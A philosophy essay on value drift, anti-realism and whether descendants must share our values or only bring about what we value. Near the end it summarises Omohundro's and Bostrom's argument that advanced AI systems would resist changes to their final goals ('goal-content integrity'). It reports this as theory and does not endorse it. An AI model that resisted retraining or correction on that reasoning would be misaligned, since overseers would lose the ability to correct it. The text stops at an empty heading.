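# Must Our Descendants Share Our Values, or Only Bring About What We Value?

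## Holding a value and getting what it is about

People care about many things that will outlast them, such as a language, a forest, the welfare of their grandchildren or the stock of human knowledge. Someone who loves a forest may want it to stand in three hundred years, and may also want there to be people then who love forests. Usually the two wishes are fulfilled together, because people who love a thing tend to look after it. Over long periods, however, one may be fulfilled without the other. Later generations may care about other things, and may or may not preserve what their ancestors loved. How much someone living now should mind this depends on what exactly they want from the future.

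Most of us seem to want something from the future after our deaths. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to suppose that each of them would live a normal life span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He expected that most would feel "profound dismay", and he inferred that things other than our own experiences matter to us. He admits that his claims about how people would react are conjectures, though they are hard to doubt. The example doesn't distinguish the wish that our descendants share our values from the wish that what we value survives, because the asteroid destroys the things we value, such as a forest, at the same moment as everyone who could value them.

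### The terms

*Present values* are what people now care about for its own sake, used here as a standard for ranking possible futures. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, a study of how human values might change, lists the usual candidates: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family and food. Most people want some of these, most obviously money, for what they bring, and the words "for its own sake" exclude such things. Ammann (2023) gives an example in *Premise one*. A man who likes chocolates wants a yellow box at hand because he believes there are some in it. When he learns that the box is empty, he loses interest in it, though his taste for chocolate has not changed, because he never cared about the box for its own sake.

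The *object* of a value is what the value is about, and to *hold* the value is to care about that object. A mother who loves music may want her son to love it too, or she may only want there to be good music in the world. Suppose he grows up indifferent to music but, as a politician, pays for an excellent orchestra for the sake of local prestige. She then has what she wanted if she only wanted there to be good music, but not if she wanted her son to love it.

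Holding a value takes more than believing that something is valuable. On Scheffler's account, a person who values a thing believes it to be valuable, is open to a range of emotions about it, feels that those emotions are fitting, and treats facts about it as reasons for acting. The politician may believe on his mother's authority that music is valuable and still not value it, because no piece moves him and he sees no reason to go to a concert in town on a free evening. So descendants could agree with all our praise of music, knowledge, or wild animals without sharing our values.

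Parents do seem to tell the two wishes apart, at least roughly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 35% of US parents with children under 18 said it was extremely or very important to them that their children grow up to have religious beliefs similar to their own (*70% of White evangelical parents say it’s very important that their kids…*; the 70% is the share among White evangelical Protestants). Good Faith Media's *U.S. Parents Value Children Being Honest More Than Holding Similar Religious Views* (2023) reports that 16% said the same of political beliefs, and Lifeway Research gives 88% for the child's financial independence. These figures are consistent with parents caring a good deal about how their children fare and only moderately about whether the children agree with them. But a devout parent may think that a child's welfare depends on faith, and so want the shared belief partly for the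 sake of that welfare. The survey cannot separate this motive from a plain wish for agreement, and it covers only people's own children, one generation on.

*Value drift* is change over time in what people, or whoever succeeds them, care about for its own sake. It happens to individuals and to whole societies. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) mentions someone who prized a life of action when young and now prefers intellectual pursuits. Danaher sorts the possible changes in a society's values by how they alter the set. The circle of beings who count may grow or shrink, as it grew with the abolition of slavery. Things may be added to or removed from the list of goods and bads. Many people in industrial countries, for example, no longer consider sex before marriage bad. Or the list may stay the same while its ranking changes.

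Some changes are harder to classify. Ammann describes a woman, Clara, who first understood honesty as not knowingly saying false things and later came to think that it also rules out deceiving people with true statements. Ammann counts this as a change of values because Clara could have refined her idea of honesty in some other direction. One could as easily say that Clara still holds the same value and now understands it better. The definition of value drift is neutral, although the word "drift" suggests decay. *A Model of Value Drift*, a summary of a master's thesis, counts as drift both growth in wisdom and the abandonment of values that people now hold dear.

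How much drift one sees also depends on whose values are "ours". A commenter on *Value Deathism*, a post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, separates the values of modern, Western, educated people from a core common to every human civilization so far, which would include not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. The first set has drifted constantly, but the core has drifted little. Scheffler uses "we" to mean himself and whoever shares the attitudes he describes, however many that turns out to be, and that usage is enough here.

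*Moral anti-realism* is the view that no moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond worth $1000, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but would be worth less if we all thought it was. Some anti-realists think that moral facts exist but depend on attitudes, as the diamond's price does. Others think that there are no moral facts, either because moral judgments do not aim at truth (noncognitivism) or because they aim at it and always fail (error theory). All three views deny that any standard independent of attitudes makes our descendants' values better or worse than ours, and for comparing futures this matters more than their differences.

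An anti-realist who wants to compare futures must therefore use somebody's attitudes. To judge *by present lights* is to use the values held now, whatever people living later think. For a very long time, as Danaher notes, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men. A landowner of 1700 who sincerely thought so, and who foresaw legal equality, would have counted it as a loss by the lights of 1700, though it is a gain by ours. The anti-realist has no independent standard by which to settle the disagreement. Anti-realism itself does not specify whose attitudes to use, or from what date, but using present values is a natural further step, because a person who ranks futures today has no other values to rank them with.

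### Four possible futures

Nesov concludes from judging in this way that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, will leave the future nowhere near as good as it could have been. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Nesov quotes in order to disagree with him, thinks it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values deviate from ours, as ours did from our ancestors'. Nesov infers how good the world will be directly from what later people care about. One of his readers questioned this inference, asking which was more important to him, that people of the future share his values or that his values be fulfilled. At least on the face of it, either could happen with or without the other, which gives four kinds of future.

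| | What we value comes about | What we value does not come about |
|---|---|---|
| **Descendants share our values** | People in the year 2400 love music much as we do. They are healthy, and they fill their concert halls. | People love music much as we do, but they have ruined their farmland. They are hungry, they have burned the instruments for fuel, and they grieve for them. |
| **Descendants do not share our values** | No melody moves anyone. People care about winning, choral singing is the national sport, and so they train hard, stay healthy and sing superbly. | People care about the accumulation of data above everything. They have turned the concert halls into archives and let their health decline, and they miss neither. |

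The data-lovers are adapted from dataism, a future "religion" that the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined and Danaher cites. Nearly everyone who judges by present values will rank the healthy music-lovers first and the data-lovers last. The hard comparison is between the hungry people who love what we love and the competitive singers who have it without caring for it. A person whose values are entirely about music and health should prefer the singers. Someone who would feel closer to the hungry music-lovers, and would count that closeness as a reason to hope for their future, also puts some value on people caring about music and health in itself.

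Sharing a value is a matter of degree, which the table does not capture. In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, a reply to Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin considers a rational species that comes after humanity, has values, and appreciates what we valued and why. According to a 2014 summary of her reply, she finds this prospect less troubling than the asteroid, even though human beings would have died out. Such successors fit neither row of the table well. They understand our values from the outside, somewhat as a historian understands a faith she does not hold, and someone who wants company in the future may find that understanding worth having.

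### A simple model

A small formula makes these comparisons easier to state. Let the worth of a future *f* by present lights be

U(f) = O(f) + λH(f)

where O is how far the objects of present values come about, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and H is how far people still hold those values, from 0 if nobody does to 10 if everybody does. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the weight that present values put on the holding itself. It works like an exchange rate, giving the number of points of O that one point of H is worth.

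Suppose that one line of descendants, the faithful heirs, share our values completely but manage the world badly, reaching O = 40 and H = 10. Another line, the capable strangers, care about other things, but their way of life happens to produce much of what we value, so they reach O = 80 and H = 0. With λ = 1, the faithful heirs score 40 + 10 = 50 and the capable strangers score 80, so a judge with that weight should prefer the strangers. The two futures tie at λ = 4, since 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, and only a judge with a higher λ should prefer the faithful heirs.

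Judged by our present values, value drift is welcome when the gain in O exceeds λ times the loss in H. Here the gain is 40 and the loss is 10, so the threshold for λ is 4. That number depends on the scales, and if H ran from 0 to 100, it would be 0.4. On either scale, siding with the faithful heirs means thinking that complete agreement with our descendants is worth more than 40 points of welfare, beauty, knowledge and the rest, which is as much as the faithful heirs produce in total.

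A judge torn between complete fidelity and complete change may have a better option in partial drift. Half-changed heirs, who have kept a good part of our values and manage tolerably, might have O = 60 and H = 6. At λ = 4, where the faithful heirs and the capable strangers tie at 80, the half-changed heirs score 84. They score highest for any λ between about 3.3 and 5. These figures are invented, and others would give a different range.

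Scheffler describes traditions as practices organized to preserve what people value beyond any one lifetime, and those who take part in them can think of their successors as "people who will share our values". Such heirs are useful because they will repair the instruments and teach the repertoire, but O already includes these benefits, so adding them to λ would count them twice. Scheffler also describes a different comfort, the thought that if we did survive into the future we would still be socially at home there. This is a wish for the company of like-minded people, whatever they produce, and λ measures wishes of this kind. Theorists who base value on preferences disagree over a similar choice, which a review from the Brown Electronic Article Review Service sets out. On the object interpretation the thing preferred has the value, and on the satisfaction interpretation the value lies in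 the preference and its fulfilment together.

The model treats "our" values as one list, although people living now differ in what they care about, and may also differ in how much they want others to go on caring about it. More seriously, adding O to λH assumes that we can determine a future's O without looking at H. This assumption fails for goods such as friendship, which exist only where someone cares in a certain way, so no future could have a high O for friendship and an H of zero. A causal link between O and H does not raise this problem. If people who do not love music tend to let orchestras die, a future like the competitive singers' is less likely, but we can still score it once we have described it.

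People take four views of these quantities. Some think only the outcome matters, which means setting λ to zero and judging the singers by their singing. Others are more pessimistic. They agree that outcomes are what count but expect descendants with different values to produce very little of what we care about, so a low H will nearly always lead to a low O. A third group thinks that being valued is part of what makes a thing good, so superb singing that moves nobody has already lost some of its worth. A fourth group wants to give weight to what our descendants will themselves care about, but the formula has no term for this.

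## Why anti-realism alone does not require shared values

An anti-realist may seem to have no choice among these four views. If nothing is valuable apart from people's attitudes, it is tempting to conclude that the value of music or wilderness must disappear along with the people who care about it. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Things are valuable only because we value them.
2. After enough value drift, our descendants will not value those things.
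3. So those things will not be valuable in our descendants' time, even if they still exist.
4. Whatever our descendants value instead is not valuable either, because we do not value it.
5. So nothing in our descendants' world will be valuable, and every drift in that direction is a loss.

If the argument were sound, the competitive singers' future would be as worthless by our present values as the data-lovers', however well they sang, and the capable strangers' 80 points of O would count for nothing. We would not need to ask how much weight our present values give to our descendants' holding them, because a future in which they didn't hold them would have no value to weigh. An error theorist, who thinks that strictly speaking nothing is valuable, would have to restate the argument in terms of what matters to us, but she might still find it tempting.

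### What makes a thing valuable and what the value is about

The argument goes wrong between its first and third steps, in how it uses the word "because". An anti-realist should agree that a thing is valuable because we care about it, in the sense that our caring explains its value. But the third step follows only if someone's caring must also exist alongside the thing, as part of what is valuable. If a man leaves his house to his niece, the house is hers because he signed the will, even though he is dead and wants nothing by the time she moves in. His signature explains her ownership without being part of what she owns. In the same way, people's caring now about a valley can make its survival in 2300 valuable by present standards, even if nobody in 2300 cares about it.

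In a Swedish essay whose title means "Value based on preference", the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes the features for which we value a thing from whatever gives rise to its value (Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*). Someone who loves a rainforest and is asked why it matters will talk about the forest, and is unlikely to mention that people like it. Rabinowicz compares this to the rules of chess. A bishop may move to a certain square because the square lies on its diagonal. A player defending the move points to the diagonal, although a convention among players explains why diagonals matter for bishops.

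Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, similarly separates the question of which things are good for a person from the question of what makes them good for her. He borrows an example about reasons from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie likes to dance, and there will be dancing at a party. His desire explains why the dancing gives him a reason to go, but unless he is very unusual, he is drawn to the dancing itself, not to the combination of dancing and desiring to dance. Van Weelden is writing about well-being, so his conclusions may not apply to forests and valleys. If anything, the separation should be easier to accept there, because a valley is not even partly a state of anyone's mind.

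### The object and satisfaction interpretations

Someone might reply that our caring is part of what is valuable, and that wills and bishops are bad comparisons. Jan Österberg defends a view of this kind. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), he and Rabinowicz develop their disagreement without resolving it. They ask what has value for its own sake according to preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should fulfil people's preferences as much as we can.

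Suppose we want the rainforest to survive, and not merely for what it brings us. On Österberg's satisfaction interpretation, it is valuable that we get what we want. On Rabinowicz's object interpretation, the forest's survival is valuable, and our wanting it makes it so. The difference is easy to miss because we get what we want exactly if the forest survives. But if we had wanted something else, the forest could have survived without anyone getting what they wanted.

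Rabinowicz links the satisfaction interpretation to a picture of the moral judge as a benevolent spectator, who steps back from her own concerns and wishes everyone well. She can hope that a friend's model railway is a success without caring about trains herself. From that distance, trains and forests may both look like accidental enthusiasms, but it still seems good that people get what they are enthusiastic about. Rabinowicz sees a similarity to Kant's view that the particular things we happen to want have no unconditional value. The satisfaction interpretation also avoids a problem for the object interpretation. If people had wanted different things, a defender of the object interpretation would have drawn up a different list of what is valuable for its own sake, which is awkward if such claims are meant to hold in every possible situation. On the satisfaction interpretation, the list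 always has the same single item.

Rabinowicz pictures a participant who enters into other people's points of view and takes over their preferences. Someone who has taken over a preference for the forest's survival sees the forest as what matters. Rabinowicz has three main complaints against Österberg's view, the first of which concerns motives. A woman wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity, and it makes no difference to anyone else whether she does. She wants the understanding, but on the satisfaction interpretation the only valuable thing is that she gets her wish, whatever it may be, and she may be indifferent to that. Her wish need not be conditional on its own existence, since she wants to understand relativity, not "to understand it provided that I want to".

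His next complaint comes from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. A person whose only preference was that her preferences be fulfilled would have no preferences to fulfil. So the satisfaction theorist depends on people's ordinary wants while denying that the things they want have any value. Rabinowicz also finds it hard to understand why getting what we want should be valuable if nothing we want is. Butler's problem seems less serious for a spectator than for someone who applies the theory to her own life, because other people will go on wanting things whatever the spectator thinks. But Brännmark (1998) points out in his reply to Rabinowicz, *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, that a spectator also has a life of her own. She would care about forests and friends for their own sake while believing, as a moral judge, that only the fulfilment of preferences matters in that way.

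I think these complaints show that satisfaction is a poor candidate for the only value, but not that it has no value. Many people seem to care, for its own sake, that others get their way, and Rabinowicz allows that this may be one value among several.

### A valley that nobody loves

A familiar objection to preference utilitarianism is that it implies nature would lose its value if we stopped caring about it. Rabinowicz thinks this objection applies only to the satisfaction interpretation. He defends the object interpretation in an "actualist" form, on which our actual preferences determine what is valuable in every situation we consider, including situations where people want other things. If on reflection we prefer that a forest survive even where nobody would care about it, then its survival is valuable there too, although it fulfils nobody's preference in that situation.

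The chess comparison fails here, since under other conventions the bishop's move might have been illegal. Rabinowicz prefers a comparison he owes to Krister Bykvist, about a one-metre umbrella. If the standard metre had been longer, people would have said that the umbrella was shorter than a metre. But its length would have been the same, and we would still describe it as a metre long in that situation. Philosophers call a term like "metre" a rigid designator, because once a convention settles what it refers to, it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. Rabinowicz thinks that "valuable" works like this, with our actual preferences in the role of the standard metre.

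Rabinowicz's cases are imagined worlds, but our descendants, if they come to exist, will be real people with real preferences. The participant takes over the preferences of actual people, which would include our descendants. Judging by present lights goes a step further than Rabinowicz, because it fixes the standard to what people want *now*.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose people now want a valley to stay wild for its own sake, whether or not anyone later cares, with a strength of 6. By 2300 nobody cares about wilderness, and people want to flood the valley and sail on it, with a strength of 4. (The example leaves out the animals for simplicity.) The table shows how much each future is worth on four ways of counting, using invented numbers.

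| Whose preferences count | Valley stays wild | Valley becomes a lake |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction:** only those people have in 2300 | 0 | 4 |
| **Satisfaction:** those people have in 2300 and those people had earlier | 6 | 4 |
| **Object:** only those people have now | 6 | 0 |
| **Object:** those people have now and those they will have in 2300 | 6 | 4 |

Rønnow-Rasmussen argues in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* that nothing in the idea of fulfilment prevents a satisfaction theorist from counting the preferences of people long dead. A wish is fulfilled when the desired event occurs, and we understand what it is to fulfil a deathbed wish. But he is uneasy about the results. Suppose Tom inherits a house and is indifferent about selling it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favours one. If Tom considers only the strength of her preferences, he should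 keep the house, against her present wish. More extremely, a world with no living beings but full of things that dead people wanted could rank above a world of living beings with satisfied preferences. Such cases give a satisfaction theorist a reason to count only the preferences that people have at the time, though Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks every simple policy on past preferences has problems.

When both interpretations count everyone's preferences, they give the same scores, which helps to explain why people confuse them. Van Weelden grants that they may likewise never differ over how well off somebody is. But they do differ over what has the value. On the object interpretation, the 6 points belong to the wild valley, while on the satisfaction interpretation they belong to the combination of the valley being wild and somebody having wanted it to be.

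The argument that every drift is a loss requires both futures to have zero value, but none of the four ways of counting gives zero for both. To get zero for the wild valley, we have to count only what people want when 2300 comes, and to get zero for the lake, we have to count only what people want now. The argument combines the timing from the satisfaction interpretation with the privilege for present people from the object interpretation, and anti-realism gives no reason to do this.

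A person may also value both futures at zero because she cares about the valley only as a place that people love, and cares nothing for sailing or those who enjoy it. This follows from her particular values, not from anti-realism, since her neighbour is also an anti-realist and wants the valley wild whether or not anyone loves it.

### Objections from the Brown reviews

Two reviews of the joint paper give reasons to doubt the object interpretation, especially in its actualist form. Van Roojen (1996) observes that the interpretation can recommend keeping the valley wild when everybody alive would rather have a lake. He doubts that such a view is utilitarian, since its defenders seem to treat people as good judges of what is valuable, whereas a utilitarian would treat people's welfare as what is valuable. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), who find neither interpretation plausible, reach the same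 verdict and insist that they are not merely disagreeing about a definition. They note that, on the object interpretation, even a world without any preferences can be valuable.

Someone who wants to rank futures need not be a utilitarian, so she can accept all this. The reviewers' description also helps her. They quote the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who takes the object interpretation to be a list of valuable things combined with a theory on which we project value onto the world. Rabinowicz resists this because he doubts that there is a sharp line between theories about the nature of value and theories about what is valuable. But if Tännsjö is right, an anti-realist account of where value comes from is compatible with a list that includes nobody's attitudes, and the step from anti-realism to shared values fails. The charge still identifies a real drawback, which is that, judged by present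 values, it can be better for people in 2300 not to get what they want.

Van Roojen's other objection is a dilemma. Few people think that raw, uninformed preferences determine what is valuable, so a defender of the object interpretation will appeal to the preferences we would have with full information, sound reasoning and appropriate emotions. If actual and possible people would still disagree under those conditions, van Roojen thinks that nothing justifies favouring the preferences of actual people, and we should be relativists. If they would all agree, favouring the preferences of actual people makes no difference.

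The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to call things valuable without adding "relative to us". An anti-realist who judges by our present values already accepts that qualification. If we and our descendants would agree under ideal conditions, that would be good news for her, because any lasting disagreement would mean that someone had missed a fact or reasoned badly.

Rabinowicz is less sure here than elsewhere. When asked why a participant should adopt only real people's preferences, he answers that there are too many possible points of view, that they might cancel each other out, and that we aren't troubled by the horrors of merely possible worlds either. He concedes that our preference for the real may be a brute fact. He also takes seriously Sven Danielsson's objection that if value stays the same however preferences vary, it cannot depend on preferences. He replies by making the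 relativity explicit. Relative to one fixed set of preferences, the same things are valuable in every situation, but relative to another set, other things are. This is close to the relativism that van Roojen recommends, and it seems to me the right position for an anti-realist.

McNaughton and Garrard also question the two pictures meant to motivate the interpretations. A spectator who wants people's lives to go well still has to know what a good life is, and detachment gives her no reason to think that it consists in getting what one wants. If she has stepped so far back that forests and trains no longer matter to her, it is unclear why fulfilling people's wishes for them should still matter. They suggest that the satisfaction interpretation gets its appeal from the ordinary utilitarian concern with welfare. Finally, they compare the metre-like use of "valuable" to the view that actual human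 responses determine what is green, so that grass would still have been green if our eyes had worked differently. Most people who hold this view do not conclude that colours are unreal. So a realist can use "valuable" in this way as well as an anti-realist, and whether value outlasts the valuers is a separate question from whether moral truths are independent of attitudes.

### Values that might have been otherwise

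This may look like a trick with words, because we tie "valuable" to our own attitudes and then say that the valley will stay valuable after those attitudes are gone. David Lewis raised this suspicion about theories like his own.

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) discusses theories on which value depends on the favourable attitudes we would take under suitable conditions. Lewis called his general position in ethics "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). On his version, a thing of the right sort is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Among the questions he says this raises, the important one for descendants is who "we" are. If "we" includes everyone who ever lives, our descendants' dispositions count as much as ours, but if it means people disposed as we are, descendants who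 have drifted far enough are excluded.

Our dispositions might also have been different. If we had been disposed to value cruelty, the theory seems to imply that cruelty would have been a value. Lewis considered fixing "value" to our actual dispositions, as the metre comparison suggests. Cruelty would then not have been a value, because our actual dispositions are against it. He thought this makes the worry harder to put into words but does not remove it. We might still have been people who admired cruelty, sincerely called it a value, and fixed the word to their dispositions just as we fix it to ours. The worry is that our attitudes could have been different, and fixing what a word refers to does not change that.

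Value drift makes the worry less hypothetical, because our descendants may come to use the word in this way about lakes. They will have as much right to fix the word as we do. Fixing it therefore cannot show that we are right and they are wrong, and the case for the object interpretation should not rest on it. But Lewis's worry doesn't save the argument that every drift is a loss, because the contingency of our attitudes doesn't change what they are about. Someone who wants the valley to stay wild after everyone has stopped caring wants exactly that, even if she could easily have wanted something else.

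Simon Blackburn's account of such judgements does not need a special theory of reference. Smith mentions him among the philosophers who deny that moral judgements express beliefs. Blackburn's quasi-realism aims to explain how these judgements can still behave much as beliefs do. He reads "cruelty would still be wrong if we approved of it" as an ordinary moral judgement, not as the claim that wrongness is independent of all attitudes, which an anti-realist could not accept. The speaker imagines a society that approves of cruelty, reacts to the suffering there with the attitudes she has now, and condemns the cruelty. Saying that cruelty would be fine as long as we approved of it would also be a moral judgement, and a nasty one, because the speaker would be letting approval excuse the suffering.

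"The valley will be worth keeping in 2300 even if nobody then cares" is a judgement of the same kind, and an anti-realist can make it without contradicting herself, even if she admits that with a different upbringing she would have disagreed. She can also judge that a village festival will be worth nothing once the villagers have lost interest, and that paying performers to keep it going would be a waste of money. In both cases she judges a future situation by the attitudes she has now, but her attitude to the festival, unlike her attitude to the valley, depends on people's enthusiasm.

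### What anti-realism leaves open

Anti-realism therefore does not settle λ, the weight that present values give to descendants' holding them. An anti-realist may have a λ of 0 or of 10, and so may favor either side in the choice between the faithful heirs and the capable strangers, which tied at λ = 4. Her λ depends on the content of her values. One way to examine them is to ask, about each thing she cares for, Rabinowicz's question of whether she would want it in a situation where nobody cared for it. If she would, as with the valley, she does not value it only as something people love. She may also wish for there to be people who love wild places, and that wish would raise her λ. Anti-realism does imply that no fact beyond people's attitudes could show her λ to be mistaken, though she may have been confused or badly informed when she arrived at it.

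A satisfaction theorist could object that this gives present people too much say. For her, the preferences of people alive in 2300 determine what is valuable in 2300, so the lake is worth 4 and the wild valley nothing. She rejects the argument that every drift is a loss even more firmly than Rabinowicz does, because she thinks new preferences are as good as old ones if people fulfil them. She would also say that λ is zero for everyone, since it makes no difference whether descendants share our preferences.

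An anti-realist who judges the future by whether our descendants get what they want still has to explain where that standard gets its authority. Perhaps she cares, for its own sake, that people get what they want, whoever they are. Then descendants' preferences have weight because she gives it to them, and someone else may give them less, or none. Or perhaps she thinks fulfilled preferences are valuable whatever anybody cares about, in which case she is no longer an anti-realist. I can't see a third answer that would bind every anti-realist to her standard.

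Many people might not accept that standard on reflection. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts, and argues that changing the preference seems right in some cases. For example, a patient who cannot recover the use of her legs may do well to stop wanting to run. But suppose we could raise descendants who wanted only what they were going to get anyway, such as a view of gravel. If their own preferences set the standard, we could hardly leave them a better future. Anyone who would rather leave them the valley, or at least the lake, cares about something besides satisfying preferences.

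## The view that only the outcome matters

Suppose a woman wants children to be healthy, rivers to be clean and old buildings to stand, even in a future where nobody cares about these things. She also wants later generations to care about them, but only because people who care about rivers, for example, keep them clean. Her λ is then 0, and she should prefer the capable strangers to the faithful heirs.

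The case for this view starts from what most values are about. A doctor who spends her career fighting malaria wants people not to have malaria. Imagine that the parasite dies out by chance in 2100, and that by 2200 nobody remembers the disease. The doctor would have everything she worked for. It would be odd for her to regret that people had stopped hating malaria, and if she did, we might suspect that she had grown attached to the campaign. While the parasite was alive, it made sense for her to want successors who hated the disease, because somebody had to keep fighting it. A defender of λ = 0 thinks that we only ever want like-minded descendants as a means to an outcome, even when it feels different.

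### Aims that people achieve better without having them

The question matters in practice mainly because caring about a thing sometimes makes it harder to bring about. The simplest example is the paradox of hedonism. A hedonist, who thinks that only happiness is good for its own sake, may find that the more directly she pursues it, the less of it she gets. Someone who keeps checking whether he is enjoying a party will probably enjoy it less than someone who doesn't.

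In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) builds a general argument on such cases. He calls a theory about what to aim at "indirectly self-defeating" for a person if trying to achieve its aims would make her achieve them less well on the whole. He sets aside people who fail because they try incompetently, such as a thief who steals for gain and keeps getting caught. In the cases he has in mind, a person can do badly even if she never chooses the worse of two acts, because the harm comes from having a certain kind of motive.

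His example is Kate, a writer who accepts hedonism about her own good. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and because she cares so much about them, she finds her work rewarding. She also works so hard that she sometimes collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while. By her own standard, she would do better to work less on those occasions. But she would do so only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse still. So she keeps the desire and accepts the collapses as its price. Her reasoning runs as follows:

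1. Kate ranks the lives open to her by how happy they would be.
2. How happy each life would be depends partly on what she wants in it.
3. In the happiest of them, she wants something else more than she wants happiness.
4. So Kate, judging by happiness alone, should prefer a life in which happiness is not her main aim.

None of these steps requires the person judging the motives to be the person who has them. Present people can take Kate's place as judge, and our descendants can take her place as writer. How much of what we value comes about will depend partly on what our descendants want. If they would bring about the most of what we value by wanting something else, then, judging by present values alone, we should prefer that they want that instead.

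The argument does not depend on hedonism. Parfit also imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver around would take him home if he promised to pay a large reward on arrival. But the man cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. Whatever the man wants from life, he would probably get more of it if he cared about keeping promises for its own sake.

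The same may hold for whole societies. If everyone always tried to make the world as good as possible, people would seldom act out of love for their friends and children or absorption in their work, which are the sources of most happiness. Parfit thinks this would probably make things worse than if people had other motives, though he treats it as partly a factual question and doesn't try to prove it. If he is right, a person who cares only about total human happiness should hope that most people in the next generation care mainly about their families, friends and work.

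### Self-effacing theories

Kate is still a hedonist who believes that happiness is the only thing good for her, but she wants something else more. Descendants whose values have drifted may not even have that belief, so the comparison needs a further step.

Parfit provides one in his discussion of "self-effacing" theories, which would lead people who accepted and acted on them to make themselves believe something else. Suppose that cheap and accurate lie detectors leave nobody able to deceive anyone. Self-interested people would then do better if they sincerely believed it rational to keep their promises even when doing so is worse for them, because others would otherwise shut them out of useful agreements. They can't adopt this belief just because it would be useful, so they hire hypnotists, who must also make them forget the hiring. Afterwards, nobody believes in pure self-interest any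 more, and everybody is better off by the standard of self-interest.

Parfit denies that this defeats the theory, because "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating". People accepted a standard, acted on it, and got what it ranks highest. Their no longer accepting it is a loss only if acceptance was among the things it ranked. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that a moral theory nobody believes is no longer effective. Parfit answers that people's new beliefs, and the good results of those beliefs, are lasting effects of their having once believed the theory.

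In his most extreme case, Satan makes anyone who believes the best moral theory act badly by its standard. If the theory forbids deceit, its believers become more deceitful despite their intentions. It would then be better, by the theory's own standard, if nobody believed it. In the forest example, suppose similarly that people who loved forests crowded into them, built cabins and started fires, while people indifferent to forests left them alone. Someone who wanted the forests to survive for their own sake should then hope that her descendants are indifferent to them.

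The argument applies more easily to descendants than to the hypnotists' clients in one way, since a new generation can have values its ancestors lacked without deceiving itself or forgetting anything. But the comparison is weaker in another way. The clients choose their new beliefs for the sake of the results, and Kate keeps her desire for the same reason, whereas in ordinary value drift nobody picks the new values for their tendency to produce what we care about now. So the argument shows that descendants could, in principle, give us everything we want from the future without sharing our values, unless the sharing is part of what we want. It doesn't show that descendants with other values would in fact do this.

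An anti-realist may have her own worry about self-effacing theories. Parfit notes that some people regard morality as a social product and hold, with John Rawls, that a moral theory is acceptable only if everybody could openly accept it. No self-effacing theory could meet that condition. Parfit leaves the dispute open, but it concerns what may serve as a society's morality. Someone who ranks futures by what she cares about isn't proposing rules for anyone to accept. She can agree that a society's moral rules must be ones everybody could openly accept, and still rank highly a future in which nobody ranks futures as she does.

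### Why agents preserve their goals

Writers on artificial intelligence have given a general explanation of why people might try hard to hand on their values even if only the outcome matters. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes as better or worse. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning books, it would start destroying the books it had protected. Judged by its present goal, that would be a disaster, so the agent has good reason to prevent the change. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist even a modification that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

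Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this aim "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to bring about what it now ultimately wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes in its final goals. The argument doesn't extend to subgoals, which a sensible agent revises as it learns more. The reason to protect final goals is instrumental. The robot protects its love of chess because a robot that loves chess will play more of it, and it need not value loving chess for its own sake. If some other goal would lead to more games, the same reasoning would favour that goal.

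Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its own final goals on purpose, and he lists four kinds of reason:

- **Signalling.** Others may be able to see what an agent wants. An agent that comes to value keeping its word for its own sake, and lets others verify this, can make deals that they would otherwise refuse.
- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
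- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may ultimately want to be moved by compassion, say, and so adopt a goal that it lacked.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a complicated set of goals will almost never affect a decision, keeping it may cost more than it is worth.

The driver stranded in the desert could have used the first kind of reason. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and lets its enemies know. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds the case of a defeated system, which would accept changes that preserve some of its original goals rather than be destroyed. People who had to choose between having heirs who shared only some of their values and having none could reason the same way, with λ at 0 throughout.

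Only a preference about one's own goals involves valuing a value for its own sake, and it can be hard to tell when a person has such a preference. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, and predicts she will come to love the child for its own sake. We can't tell from her decision alone whether she wants to become a person who loves someone in that way, or wants the experience and role of being a parent, with the change in her values coming as a result.

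People with aims that outlast them depend on their descendants much as the robot depends on its later self. Bostrom suggests that for software, which can copy itself and change bodies, continuity of goals might be a key part of survival. For a person who wants a cathedral finished in two hundred years, it makes little difference whether the builders are related to her, as long as they want to finish it.

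### A means that has come to feel like an end

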